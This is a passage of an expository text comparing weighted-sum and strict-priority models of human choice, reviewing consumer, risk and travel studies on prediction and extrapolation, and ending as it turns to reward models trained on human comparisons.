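No other single score could match her perfectly either, because her choices can be circular. Suppose one scheme saves 2 expected lives and \$6 million, a second saves 2.6 and \$4 million, and a third saves 3.2 and \$2 million. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the differences in lives are too small to count. But she prefers the third to the first, because it saves 1.2 more lives. Any score that ranked the first above the second and the second above the third would also rank the first above the third. The weighted sum with $r = 3.5$ values a life at \$7 million, so it ranks the third scheme highest and gets two of these three pairs wrong, but it agrees with her on 96% of pairs overall.

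## How well the models predict new choices of the same kind

Weighted sums and priority rules can both reproduce most recorded choices, so researchers test which describes people better by comparing how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting. Three teams have done this with the choices of real people. The weighted sum did better in one study and the priority rule in another, while in the third the result depended on the product.

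### Phones, computers, ski jackets and tablets

Yee and colleagues showed 339 students 32 smartphones with different combinations of the 16 yes/no features. About half of the students ranked all 32. The rest first picked the phones they would seriously consider, six or seven on average, and ranked only those. After a short intelligence test meant to clear their memories, everyone ranked two new sets of four phones on a different kind of screen. Each set contains six pairs, so each person had 12 held-out pairs.

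The priority rule in this study can rank single features in any order and treat each as a reason to accept or reject a phone. A student might first reject anything at \$499, then favour phones that flip open. There are more than a billion billion such rules for 16 features, too many to try one by one. But the number of pairs that a feature predicts wrongly depends only on which features come before it, not on their order. Yee and colleagues' algorithm therefore has to check only 65,536 sets of features, and it finds a student's best-fitting rule in about two seconds.

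They estimated weighted sums in two ways. A hierarchical Bayes logit estimates everyone's weights together, using the rest of the sample as a prior for each person. A linear programming method fits each person's weights separately to minimize violations of that person's stated order.

Yee and colleagues also reanalysed data that Peter Lenk and others published in 1996. In that study, 201 people used a 10-point scale to rate 16 computers described by 13 yes/no features, then rated four more as a holdout for testing predictions. Yee and colleagues kept only the order of the ratings.

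Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, had 142 people rank and rate 18 ski jackets. The jackets differed in price, waterproofness and four yes/no features such as ventilation zips. The researchers estimated each person's weights by ordinary regression and each person's priorities with Yee and colleagues' algorithm. They held out two jackets at a time, in all 153 possible ways, and predicted which jacket the person would prefer in each of the 33 pairs that included at least one of the two.

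Kohli and colleagues used data on 137 people interested in buying a tablet. Each made 15 choices among three tablets, and each choice gave two pairs, the chosen tablet against each of the others. The researchers withheld two of a person's 30 pairs at random, estimated the models on the other 28, and repeated this ten times. They compared a mixed logit with several ways of finding a priority rule.

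The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model predicted correctly. The smartphone and computer rows use the hierarchical Bayes logit, and the tablet row uses the priority rule that predicted best. Dieckmann and colleagues reported error rates, so the ski jacket figures are 100 minus those rates.

| Product and task | Weighted sum, fitted pairs | Weighted sum, held-out pairs | Priority rule, fitted pairs | Priority rule, held-out pairs |
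|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones, ranking | 87.1 | 74.3 | 95.5 | 74.5 |
| Computers, rating | 90.6 | 82.7 | 89.9 | 79.0 |
| Ski jackets, ranking | 92.1 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 81.3 |
| Ski jackets, rating | 93.5 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| Tablets, choice | 84.4 | 76.4 | 94.7 | 81.8 |

Most of these differences are small. The smartphone gap of 0.2 points comes to about eight pairs out of more than 4,000. The gap for ranked ski jackets is less than one pair in each set of 33. The priority rule had a clearer advantage when predicting which of four smartphones a student would rank first, with 59.7% correct against 54.9% for each of the two weighted sums. On the computer data, the two models' scores for predicting the first choice differed by the equivalent of one person out of 201.

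### A better fit with worse predictions

Of the three models in the smartphone study, the linear programming method fitted the most pairs (96.9%) but predicted the fewest held-out pairs (73.7%). The logit's fit was almost ten percentage points lower, but its predictions were slightly better.

The same problem is more extreme in the tablet data. When Kohli and colleagues fitted a separate logit to each person, it reproduced that person's choices almost perfectly but predicted only 76% of the withheld pairs. With 18 weights to estimate from 15 choices, such a logit can fit nearly anyone's choices. The mixed logit, which uses information from the other shoppers, fitted the choices much less closely but predicted about equally well.

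A logit fitted separately to each person can also predict the right option and still give bad probabilities. Cao and colleagues tested this with a survey in which 822 people each made 16 choices between two energy policies. The policies differed in their mix of electricity sources, monthly bill, climate emissions and health-related pollution. The researchers fitted the models to ten of each person's choices and predicted the other six. The logit most often got five or all six right. But for 642 people, or 78%, it gave at least one probability of exactly 0 or 1, as we would expect when the choices are separated.

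Such extreme probabilities affect a score based on probabilities, because a model receives an infinite penalty if it gave zero probability to what a person chose. Cao and colleagues could not compute their usual score for those 642 people. The extreme probabilities do not affect a count of correct predictions, so an analyst who uses that count could approve a model that an analyst who scores probabilities would reject.

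### A limit on how unequal the weights can be

A weighted sum with sufficiently skewed weights makes the same choices as a strict priority, so a close result between the two models does not tell us whether people make trade-offs. Yee and colleagues therefore also tested weighted sums that could not become so skewed. They required that no weight be more than $q$ times any other:

$$w_i \le q\,w_j \quad \text{for every pair of attributes } i \text{ and } j.$$

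With $q = 1$ all the weights are equal, and with no limit on $q$ the model is an ordinary weighted sum.

In his doctoral thesis, *Inferring Noncompensatory Choice Heuristics*, Yee (2006) explains why he did not simply ban noncompensatory weights. An analyst could require each weight to be no larger than the sum of the others, but the remaining attributes could still follow a strict priority among themselves. With weights of 6, 4, 2 and 1, for example, the 6 is less than 4 + 2 + 1, but the 4 outweighs the 2 and the 1 together. Yee saw no way to rule out every such pattern with a manageable number of constraints.

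He chose $q = 4$ after testing the method on simulated people. He started with weights for 16 features that doubled from one feature to the next, then varied how unequal they were, so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest ran from 1:1 through 4:1 and 256:1 to 65,536:1. For each ratio he simulated 1,000 people, added random errors to their scores for the 32 phones, and had them rank the phones by the resulting scores. He then checked how much of the error-free ranking each fitted model recovered.

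A weighted sum with a limit of 2 did better for simulated people whose weights were fairly equal, and the priority rule did better for those whose weights were highly skewed. Yee judged a limit of 4 to be a reasonable dividing line because the two models were then equally accurate at a moderate ratio. But even his most skewed simulated people were strict mainly about their first few features. Their top feature accounted for about half of the total weight and their fifth for under 3%, while the random errors had a spread of at least 20% of the total.

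The effect of a limit of 4 also depends on the number of attributes. With four or more yes/no attributes, it rules out a full strict priority, because the top weight would have to be more than four times the smallest. It allows the official's priority over three yes/no questions, since weights of 4, 2 and 1 are within the limit.

On the smartphone data, predictions improved as Yee and colleagues relaxed the limit $q$. With $q = 4$, the priority rule predicted held-out pairs better than the weighted sum for 56% of students and worse for 43%, and its average accuracy was about five points higher. On the computer data, the limited model predicted 66.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the priority rule and 82.7% for the unlimited logit.

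These results are weaker evidence for strict priorities than they may seem. The limit applies to every pair of attributes, so the model also fits people badly if they trade off some attributes but hardly care about others. If price can have at most four times the weight of any of the other 12 computer features, including colour, it can never account for more than a quarter of the total weight. Someone who cares a lot about price and memory and nothing about colour would therefore fit this model badly, even if they always traded price against memory at a fixed rate.

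Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, reviewed research on how shoppers decide which products to consider and found a similar pattern across categories. Noncompensatory rules often predicted better than weighted sums with a limit on $q$, but the unlimited weighted sum was "hard to beat". In one of these studies, researchers used people's answers about mobile phones to predict which of 32 phones those people would consider three weeks later. The unlimited weighted sum predicted as well as the noncompensatory rules.

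### Why the studies disagree

The task may explain part of the difference. Someone who ranks products sees them all at once and can compare them one attribute at a time, while someone who rates them sees one product at a time and has to form an overall impression of each. Dieckmann and colleagues therefore expected the priority rule to do relatively better on rankings. Their participants did both tasks, and the weighted sum led by 2.6 points on rankings and 5.1 points on ratings. The other studies fit this idea, since the weighted sum did better on the computer ratings and the priority rule did better on the tablet choices. But the weighted sum also did better on the ski jacket rankings, so something else must matter too.

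Dieckmann and colleagues suggest that their task was simpler than the smartphone task. It had 18 products instead of 32 and fewer features, and two attributes, waterproofness and price, mattered far more than the rest. People may find it easy enough to trade off two attributes. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Yee and colleagues gave a further 86 students only 16 phones and found no significant change in how the priority rule compared with the limited weighted sum. But these students picked phones to consider before ranking them, and a full ranking might have given a different result. The computers had more attributes than the smartphones or the ski jackets, and the weighted sum did better for the computers.

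The estimation method mattered at least as much as the choice between weights and priorities. On the computer data, linear programming predicted 73.4% of held-out pairs, 9.3 points below the hierarchical Bayes logit, although both estimate a weighted sum. If Yee and colleagues had used only linear programming, they would have found that the priority rule did better on computers as well. In Lenk's original analysis of the ratings, a hierarchical Bayes model correctly predicted people's favourite of the four held-out computers 68.7% of the time, compared with 63.7% for ordinary regression and 40.8% for a model that sorted people into a few groups.

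The method matters for priority rules too, as the tablet data show.

| Method | Fitted pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Priority rule, local search | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Priority rule, greedy algorithm | 87.3% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule, randomized algorithm | 94.7% | 81.8% |

The local search starts from an arbitrary order of features and swaps two of them whenever that improves the fit. The greedy algorithm builds the order step by step. The randomized algorithm first fits Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model to a person's choices, then draws 1,000 priority orders from it and keeps the one that gets the most pairs right. Kohli and colleagues would have found almost no difference between priorities and weights if they had used only the local search.

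We also can't compare accuracy directly between products. In the tablet study, no option dominated another in the same set, so there were no easy pairs to raise the scores. The smartphone holdout came after a break and used a different screen, so its scores also reflect changes in the students' own answers. People judged the held-out ski jackets along with all the others. Accuracy also depends on the amount of data. The priority rule predicted 81% of held-out pairs for students who had ranked all 32 phones and 69% for those who had ranked only the ones they would consider. A full ranking gives 496 pairs to learn from, while the shorter task gave 183 on average.

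Hauser and colleagues add that a high score is easy to get on some tasks. If people consider only 20% of the products they see, a model that predicts they will consider none of them is right 80% of the time.

### Do these people have strict priorities?

The priority rules in the smartphone study ranked single features, so they were looser than the official's priority over whole attributes. Yee and colleagues also tested a stricter version that had to finish with each attribute before moving to the next. It fitted 82.6% of pairs and predicted 65.8%, well below the looser rule and both weighted sums, but it predicted better than the looser rule for about a third of the students. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* similarly found that far fewer people followed the standard rule than followed some variant of it.

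Even a perfect fit does not show whether a person chose by strict priority or by making trade-offs. Kohli and colleagues' randomized algorithm found a priority rule that reproduced the choices in all 30 pairs for 39% of the tablet shoppers. But logit models fitted to each person separately also fit almost everyone nearly perfectly, so many of these shoppers could equally have been making trade-offs.

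The ski jacket study allows a better check, because each person did two tasks. The priority rule predicted rankings better than the weighted sum for 50 people (35%) and ratings better for 36 (25%). If these people had strict priorities about ski jackets, we would expect mostly the same people in both groups. Only 16 were in both, and about 13 would be expected by chance. Dieckmann and colleagues conclude that many people use different strategies for different tasks. Some of the priority rule's successes may also have been luck, since the differences for individuals were often small.

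They also expected ski instructors to have clearer priorities than other people, because experts are better at ignoring what does not matter. But the 27 instructors in the sample did not differ significantly from the other participants in which model predicted their choices better.

Two models that predict held-out choices about equally well can still lead an analyst to different decisions. Hauser and colleagues describe a study of handheld GPS devices that compared a weighted sum with rules for deciding which devices to consider, such as "a bright display and a low price, or a long battery life". The weighted sum predicted almost as well as the rules on a new set of 32 devices. On average its weights favoured the Magellan brand over Garmin, which implied that a device would gain market share by switching from Garmin to Magellan. Under the rules, the same switch would lose market share, because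 only 12% of people screened devices by brand and 82% of those wanted a Garmin. For a device that added an extra-bright display and raised its price by \$50, the weighted sum predicted an 11% gain in share. The rules predicted a gain of only 2%, because people who insisted on a bright display also tended to reject high prices.

The held-out products in the smartphone, computer, ski jacket and tablet data were new combinations of features and prices that people had already seen. Every tablet cost between \$169 and \$499, for example, so no two differed in price by more than \$330. Suppose one shopper gives strict priority to having an iPad, and another would pay up to \$400 extra for one. Within that price range, both would choose an iPad over any other tablet that differed only in brand and price, whether the analyst uses the pair for estimation or holds it out.

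## What the models predict for larger trade-offs than any observed

Once the price gap passes \$400, for example at \$450, the shopper with a strict priority still buys the iPad and the other does not. A weighted sum fitted to either shopper's choices has a single exchange rate between brand and price, so it predicts that the shopper will give up the iPad at some price.

### The crossing point

Gradient descent on the official's error-free record leads towards weights of 11 for a life and 1 for a million dollars. The roundabout saves 3 lives and \$2 million, so with these weights it scores 3 × 11 + 2 = 35. Suppose the alternative is a scheme that saves 2 lives but more money. If it saves \$12 million, which is \$10 million more than the roundabout saves and the largest difference in the record, it scores 34 and still ranks below the roundabout. At \$13 million the two schemes tie. At \$14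 million the alternative scores 36, because an extra \$12 million outweighs a life in this model. The model then ranks the alternative first, but the official would still approve the roundabout, which saves more lives.

In general, if one scheme saves $\Delta L$ more lives and the other saves $\Delta M$ more money, the model switches from lives to money at

$$\Delta M = \Delta L \times \frac{w_{\text{lives}}}{w_{\text{money}}}.$$

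We can call this the crossing point. Every finite exchange rate has one, and a higher rate moves it further out. At \$11 million per life, the model predicts that a person will choose \$12 million over one life, \$23 million over two and \$34 million over three. At \$1 billion per life, it predicts that they will choose slightly more than \$1 billion over one life.

A new pair can lie beyond the crossing point even if its difference in money is no larger than those already in the record. The official's record contains differences of \$10 million, but only whole numbers of lives. If the department starts to compare schemes by expected lives, one scheme may be expected to save 0.9 more lives while the other saves \$10 million more. The lead in lives is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 points, so the model chooses the money.

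The tablet shopper's model, with weights of 9 for storage, 3 for memory and 1 for battery life, has the same weakness. It works only because battery life in the study varied by no more than two hours. A new 32 GB tablet with a 17-hour battery and the least memory would score 9 + 10 = 19, while the 64 GB tablet with a 7-hour battery and the same memory scores 18. The shopper would still choose the 64 GB tablet for its storage.

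### Widening the range

The agreement formula for uniformly distributed differences shows how quickly such errors accumulate. With a life valued at \$20 million and differences of up to 5 expected lives and \$10 million, the rescaled exchange rate $r$ was 10. If the differences in money can be 100 times larger, $r$ falls to 0.1, even though the value of a life stays the same.

The earlier formula holds only when $r$ is at least 1, so we need another one for smaller values. In a conflict pair, the additive chooser agrees with the official if $|d_2| < r|d_1|$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the rescaled differences in lives and money. When $r$ is at most 1, the chance of this for a given $|d_1|$ is $r|d_1|$. The average value of $|d_1|$ is one half, and half of all pairs are conflict pairs, so

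$$\text{agreement on conflict pairs} = \frac{r}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement on all pairs} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r}{4}.$$

| Largest difference in money | $r$ | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement on conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 10 | 97.5% | 95% |
| \$50 million | 2 | 87.5% | 75% |
| \$100 million | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| \$200 million | 0.5 | 62.5% | 25% |
| \$1 billion | 0.1 | 52.5% | 5% |

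In the last row, the model is wrong about 95% of conflict pairs. Its predictions nearly match the choices of someone who gives strict priority to money. Its overall accuracy stays above half only because it still predicts the pairs without a conflict correctly. Accuracy on a holdout drawn from the original range would be 97.5% in every row.

The table would be the same if money stayed within \$10 million and the largest difference in lives shrank to a twentieth of a life, because $r$ depends only on the ratio of the two ranges.

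More data from the original range would help in this example, because expected lives vary continuously. With enough pairs, the official will eventually choose a hundredth of an expected life over \$9 million, and a weighted sum can reproduce that choice only if it values a life at more than \$900 million. In a typical error-free record of 200 pairs from the original range, the highest value per life that any choice requires is about \$145 million. A model with that value would predict 36% of conflict pairs correctly after the range of money widened 100-fold. With 2,000 pairs, the required value is about ten times as high, and the model would predict 93% correctly.

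This improvement depends on the official never making a mistake and always noticing tiny differences in expected lives. If the options can differ only by whole lives, there is no improvement, because pairs that differ by less than \$10 million can never require a rate above \$10 million per life, however many pairs there are.

### Growing more confident while wrong

The next table gives the logit model's predicted chance that the official will choose one life over various sums of money, using two sets of weights. The second set is what longer training might produce. The official actually chooses the life in every row.

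| Extra money offered against one life | Weights of 11 and 1 | Weights of 55 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 million | 73% | 99.3% |
| \$11 million | 50% | 50% |
| \$12 million | 27% | 0.7% |
| \$15 million | 1.8% | Below 0.001% |
| \$20 million | 0.01% | Below 0.001% |
| \$40 million | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |

A logit probability depends on how far a pair is from the crossing point, not on how far it is from the data. The model's prediction is therefore close to 50% at \$11 million, just outside the observed range, and close to 0% or 100% at \$40 million, where the data offer much less support. An analyst who asked a human to check only the predictions close to 50% would miss the one at \$40 million.

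Longer training improves the model's fit to the record, but it also raises the probability the model assigns to wrong predictions outside the record. Penalties on large weights help less than we might hope. With a penalty of strength 1 on the small record of 31 pairs, the model assigned a probability of only 65% to the official choosing one life over \$10 million, but 99.3% to her taking \$40 million.

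If the department asked her the \$40 million question, her answer would lower the 11-to-1 model's log-likelihood by 29. An answer that the model gave a 50% probability lowers it by 0.69, so this one answer would lower it as much as 42 of those.

### Two studies of prediction outside the fitted range

Researchers have studied two related problems, though not with strict-priority choosers. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox asked how well a model fitted to a person's choices between some lotteries predicts that person's choices between others. He simulated people with fixed attitudes to risk, using the design of a 1994 experiment by Hey and Orme. Each simulated person made 100 choices to fit the model and 50 to test it.

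The lotteries paid four equally spaced sums, written here as 0, 1, 2 and 3. The estimation pairs involved 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 3. The test pairs involved 1, 2 and 3. Every sum in the test had therefore appeared in the estimation pairs, but 2 and 3 had never appeared in the same pair. Going from the estimation pairs to the test pairs is a much smaller step than going from \$10 million to \$40 million.

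Wilcox measured how well the models' predictions explained the variation between people in their share of safe choices. A forecaster who knew everyone's true choice probabilities could explain 60% to 70% of this variation. The estimated models typically explained barely 10%, even when Wilcox fitted the same kind of model that had generated the choices. Counting how often each person had picked the safer lottery in the first 100 choices predicted the differences between people better than the models did. The predicted probabilities were also badly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often people made the choices.

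Wilcox traces these failures to estimation from small samples, and they would disappear with enough choices per person. The official's model would fail even with unlimited data on whole lives, because its formula has a crossing point and her rule has none. An analyst who sees poor predictions in a new setting cannot immediately tell which problem caused them. Wilcox warns that researchers may reject a good model of risky choice for this reason.

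Liu and Wang (2024), in *Binary Outcome Models with Extreme Covariates*, study yes/no predictions when an input takes extreme values. Their running example is the chance that a country defaults when its debt is very high relative to its income. They argue that logit models can be badly biased in such cases because the logistic curve assumes that large random errors are extremely rare. More flexible methods avoid that assumption but become imprecise where there are few observations.

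Their alternative starts from Bayes' theorem. If $x$ is the input and $Y$ is the outcome, the odds of a yes are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{f(x \mid Y=1)\,P(Y=1)}{f(x \mid Y=0)\,P(Y=0)},$$

where $f$ is the density of $x$ among cases with each outcome. Many economic quantities have heavy tails, so that for large $x$ these densities fall roughly like powers of $x$. If the powers are $-\alpha_1 - 1$ and $-\alpha_0 - 1$, the odds are proportional to $x^{\alpha_0 - \alpha_1}$. Liu and Wang show that estimating this relationship amounts to fitting a logit to the extreme observations with the logarithm of $x$ as the input.

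Using the logarithm of the money makes the predicted odds grow much more slowly. With a weight of 1 per million dollars, going from \$12 million to \$24 million multiplies an ordinary logit's odds in favour of the money by about 163,000. With the logarithm and a weight of 2, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 4. In Liu and Wang's simulations, their method forecast outcomes at extreme inputs better than ordinary logits and flexible methods did. It also forecast most accurately in their study of how falling local house prices affected the riskiness of small American banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

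This method would not help the analyst of the road schemes, because it needs some extreme observations and the record has none. Taking the logarithm of the sum would make the predictions less overconfident, but with any positive weight on money, the model would still predict that a large enough sum is chosen over the life. Someone who holds to a strict priority does not become less likely to choose the life as the sum grows.

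### Steep or strict?

So far the official has had a strict priority by assumption, but a critic might reply that real people only appear to have one. On this view, a real official would surely give up a life if offered enough money for hospitals or flood defences, so the weighted sum would predict choices involving large sums better than the strict rule.

The record cannot settle this. Consider three officials who all approve the same schemes in all 200 pairs:

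| | One life or \$10 million | One life or \$40 million | One life or \$100 million | One life or \$2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for lives | Life | Life | Life | Life |
| Adds, valuing a life at \$50 million | Life | Life | Money | Money |
| Strict up to \$1 billion, then takes the money | Life | Life | Life | Money |
| Fitted model, \$11 million per life | Life | Money | Money | Money |

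Economists describe the second official as having steep indifference curves, which means she would need a great deal of money to make up for a life. If the department asks all three officials about \$40 million, they still agree. If it asks about \$100 million, the second official takes the money, which shows that her priority was not strict. The department can't distinguish the other two unless it asks about more than \$1 billion.

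If the official deliberately chooses the money even once, that can therefore refute a strict priority. No finite number of choices can confirm one, because however large an amount the official turns down, a steeper exchange rate would also explain the refusal.

Work on the foundations of utility theory reaches a similar conclusion. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) considers separability, one of the axioms used to prove that a utility function exists. No observations could refute it. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom the paper quotes, regards the axiom as something we have to accept in order to use a certain mathematical model. Continuity is more complicated. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) quotes Köbberling and Wakker as saying that continuity's main empirical content is solvability, which means roughly that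 we can adjust one attribute until the chooser is indifferent. They add that nobody has clearly identified what else continuity implies for finite data. The official never becomes exactly indifferent between schemes that save different numbers of lives, but an analyst could show this only by trying every possible adjustment.

An analyst can infer more by assuming that preferences are continuous. *Preference Identification* (2018) gives conditions under which a finite experiment can approximate a person's preference as closely as the analyst likes, using continuity to fill the gaps between observed choices. This works within a range that the choices gradually fill, but it does not show what a person would choose at \$40 million if the record stops at \$10 million. A strict priority over continuous attributes also violates the continuity assumption.

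A Bayesian analyst runs into the same difficulty. Suppose she is sure that the official uses a weighted sum, and she considers every exchange rate between \$10 million and \$10 billion per life equally likely on a logarithmic scale. She should predict an 80% chance that the official chooses a life over \$40 million. If her upper limit is \$100 million, the prediction drops to 40%. The official's record is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what she believed beforehand.

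The critic's argument also gives the fitted model only limited support. A weighted sum has the right form for the official who values a life at \$50 million, because she does add values together. But the fitted rate of \$11 million still gives the wrong prediction for every choice between one life and a sum from \$11 million to \$50 million. The maximum-margin rate is close to the bottom of the range that reproduces the record, so unless an additive official's true rate is between \$10 million and \$11 million, the model makes her look more willing to give up lives than she is.

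### Do people who say "never" mean it?

Direct evidence on the critic's claim comes from psychologists who study "protected values", which people say they would not trade for any benefit. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments on how firmly people hold them.

In the first, an interviewer read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals. The students said that 57% of these were unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine benefits that would justify the actions they had ruled out, they could do so for about half. Most still did not change their answers, and on average only 10% of the absolute refusals became conditional.

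In a later experiment with a comparison group, people who had to think of counterexamples reduced their share of absolute refusals from 48% to 34% on the items they had thought about. On the other items, the share stayed at 46% to 47%.

The sixth experiment is the closest to an extrapolation test. Forty-nine people imagined they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits ranged from cheaper wheat for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species. For each combination of benefit and harm, people rated the wheat at various probabilities and also said whether it was acceptable only if there was no harm. The table shows how often they approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

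| Probability of the harm | Cases without an absolute objection | Cases with an absolute objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People who had said they would accept no harm approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the risk was small enough. To test whether people were treating very small probabilities as zero, Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm in their seventh experiment. People with protected values responded to both the probability and the amount. They accepted the action more than half the time when it carried a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a single instance of harm, such as the loss of one species. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

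This supports the critic's view that many declared absolutes are not absolute, but it gives much less support to any particular exchange rate. Suppose an official accepts a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of one death in return for \$1 million. If she decides by a weighted sum, she values a life at less than \$10 trillion. Her exchange rate is then finite, but she could still choose saving a life over \$40 million, or over \$40 billion.

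These experiments also approached the extreme from one side, by making the harm smaller. In a straight weighted sum, shrinking the harm is equivalent to increasing the benefit, but in other models it is not. As Baron and Leshner note, a person can consistently trade at low probabilities and refuse at high ones if the utility of the benefit has a maximum. For example, suppose an official's utility is

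$$U = L + 0.001\,\frac{M}{1+M},$$

where $L$ is expected lives and $M$ is millions of dollars. Starting from no savings, she accepts \$1 million in return for any risk of one death below 1 in 2,000. But the money term can never exceed 0.001, so she refuses a risk above 1 in 1,000 whatever the sum. In choices between whole lives and money, she is indistinguishable from someone with a strict priority at every sum. An analyst who saw her accept small risks and extended that exchange rate to whole lives would get those choices wrong.

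Baron and Leshner asked people for judgments about policy, and they caution that their results do not predict behaviour. They found that in more than half of the cases with an absolute objection, people refused even at the lowest risk. Some of those refusals may reflect a strict priority, and others may reflect an exchange rate beyond the range the questions tested.

Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, tested whether people who appear not to trade would do so if given the right offer. They asked 203 university students to choose between future health states that differed in timing and duration. Each answer determined the next trade-off, so a student who kept favouring one attribute got increasingly different offers. Only one student never traded. Cairns, van der Pol and Lloyd (2002), in *Decision making heuristics and the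 elicitation of preferences*, used the same approach and also found little sign that people were following simple rules. However, few people hold sacred beliefs about the timing of an illness, so the same method might find more refusals to trade if it asked about deaths or extinctions.

Other researchers think some values do work differently. *The price of your soul* presents brain-imaging evidence that people process sacred values as absolute rules about right and wrong rather than as costs and benefits. *What Sustains Wars* draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters and warns that trying to buy them off with material incentives could well backfire. If a larger offer makes people less willing to accept, a weighted sum with a positive weight on money predicts the wrong direction. Strict priority does not explain this either, since it implies that the money would make no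 difference.

### Steep trade-offs in travel surveys

In transport surveys, a narrow range of questions often seems enough to make people appear to choose by strict priority. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, examined three Norwegian surveys in which people chose between pairs of journeys. Depending on the survey and the set of questions, 21% to 41% of people always chose the journey that was best on one particular attribute, usually price or travel time.

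Most of the options in the surveys were based on each person's usual journey, with times and prices 25% above and below the usual ones. Suppose a driver's usual trip costs €2 and takes 30 minutes. The options can then cost €1.50, €2 or €2.50 and take 22.5, 30 or 37.5 minutes. The highest rate the driver can be asked to pay for saving time is €1 for 7.5 minutes, or €8 an hour. A driver who values an hour at €9 will choose the faster trip every time, if the third attribute in the survey doesn't affect the choice.

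Using 50% instead of 25% would not help, because the highest price would become €2 for 15 minutes, which is still €8 an hour. Finding out whether this driver ever trades requires a survey with a wider range of prices relative to the steps in time.

Killi and colleagues conclude that steep trade-offs and narrow ranges explain most of the apparent strict priorities. In the survey of drivers, people rated beforehand how much the difference between each attribute's best and worst levels mattered to them. About 77% of the answers that followed one attribute came from people who had called its range "very important", compared with 42% among people who traded. Higher-income travellers were more likely to always choose the faster journey, and in several question sets lower-income travellers were more likely to always choose the cheaper one.

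A steep exchange rate naturally explains the effect of income, because richer people tend to pay more to save time. The importance ratings are weaker evidence for a steep rate, because someone with a strict priority for short journeys would also say that travel time was very important.

Killi and colleagues also report how many people chose by the same attribute in every set of questions. This seems more informative, because a strict priority for time or price should not depend on which other attributes appear in the questions. In each of three sets, 17% to 22% of drivers always chose the faster trip, but only 8% did so in all three. In the Oslo survey, 14% to 24% always chose the cheapest journey in each set, and 6% did so in all three. However, a single slip in any set excluded someone from the count for all three.

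The surveys could not directly distinguish strict priorities from steep exchange rates. Killi and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would have required giving different groups of people different ranges of trade-offs. If steep exchange rates explained the apparent priorities, fewer people should choose by a single attribute when the range is wider.

### A lower bound on the exchange rate

The official's choices do tell the analyst something definite about large trade-offs. Hess and colleagues set out how to extract it in a survey about travel time and cost, and the method carries over to road schemes. For each conflict pair, divide the difference in money by the difference in lives:

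$$v = \frac{\Delta M}{\Delta L}.$$

If the official maximizes a weighted sum and never makes a mistake, choosing the lives shows that her exchange rate is at least $v$, and choosing the money shows that it is at most $v$. She never chose money in a conflict pair, so her record sets only a lower limit. Her rate is above \$10 million per life and may be infinite.

This limit determines some choices outside the record. If one scheme saves 3 more lives and another saves \$25 million more, the money is far beyond anything she has seen, but $v$ is only \$8.3 million. Every weighted sum that reproduces her record ranks the first scheme higher, and so does a strict priority. For one life against \$40 million, $v$ is \$40 million, and the record doesn't determine the choice, because a steep adder might choose either, depending on her rate.

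A rate of \$11 billion can fit the record as well as one of \$11 million, so the likelihood doesn't determine how far above \$10 million the rate is. Reporting only \$11 million hides this, because it looks like an ordinary estimate with some error on either side.

Slips can make the figure look even more trustworthy. When the official erred 5% of the time both on ties and on choices between one life and \$10 million, the logit's estimate was again \$11 million, but the likelihood now had a peak there. With 100 choices of each kind, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about \$10.6 million to \$11.4 million, and with 10,000 of each, about \$10.96 million to \$11.04 million.

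The precision comes entirely from the logit's assumption that people slip more often when two options are close in utility. Under that assumption, a 5% error rate measures how far the life exceeds the \$10 million in utility. But the official slips for reasons unrelated to money, such as misreading a column. More data therefore gives a more precise estimate of her error rate, but only false precision about a trade she has never made.

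The pattern of errors can still be useful if the record includes many different sums. An additive official with logit errors would slip more often as the money approached her crossing point, so a rise in errors between \$5 million and \$10 million would suggest that the crossing point is near. We would expect a constant error rate from a strict priority with random slips, but a crossing point well beyond \$10 million could produce almost the same pattern.

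Without asking the official about larger sums, an analyst can report that she values a life at more than \$10 million and mark the \$40 million choice as undetermined, so the department knows it has to ask her. If the analyst reports \$11 million instead, the model recommends the money with near certainty, which is wrong whether her priority is strict or she uses a weighted sum and values a life at \$50 million.

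## What follows for reward models trained on human choices

The road department can ask the official about the \$40 million choice before it acts on her fitted model. Developers who train AI systems on human choices can rarely check with people this way. They fit a model to people's comparisons, then train a second system to produce whatever that model scores highly, and nobody reviews most of the second system's choices.

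### From comparisons to a score

To train a reward model for a chatbot, developers collect prompts with two responses each and ask people, called labellers, which response they prefer. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe the usual design. A language model processes the prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and produces a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_d$, called features. A final linear layer turns these into a single score:

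$$r(x,y) = w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + \dots + w_dz_d.$$

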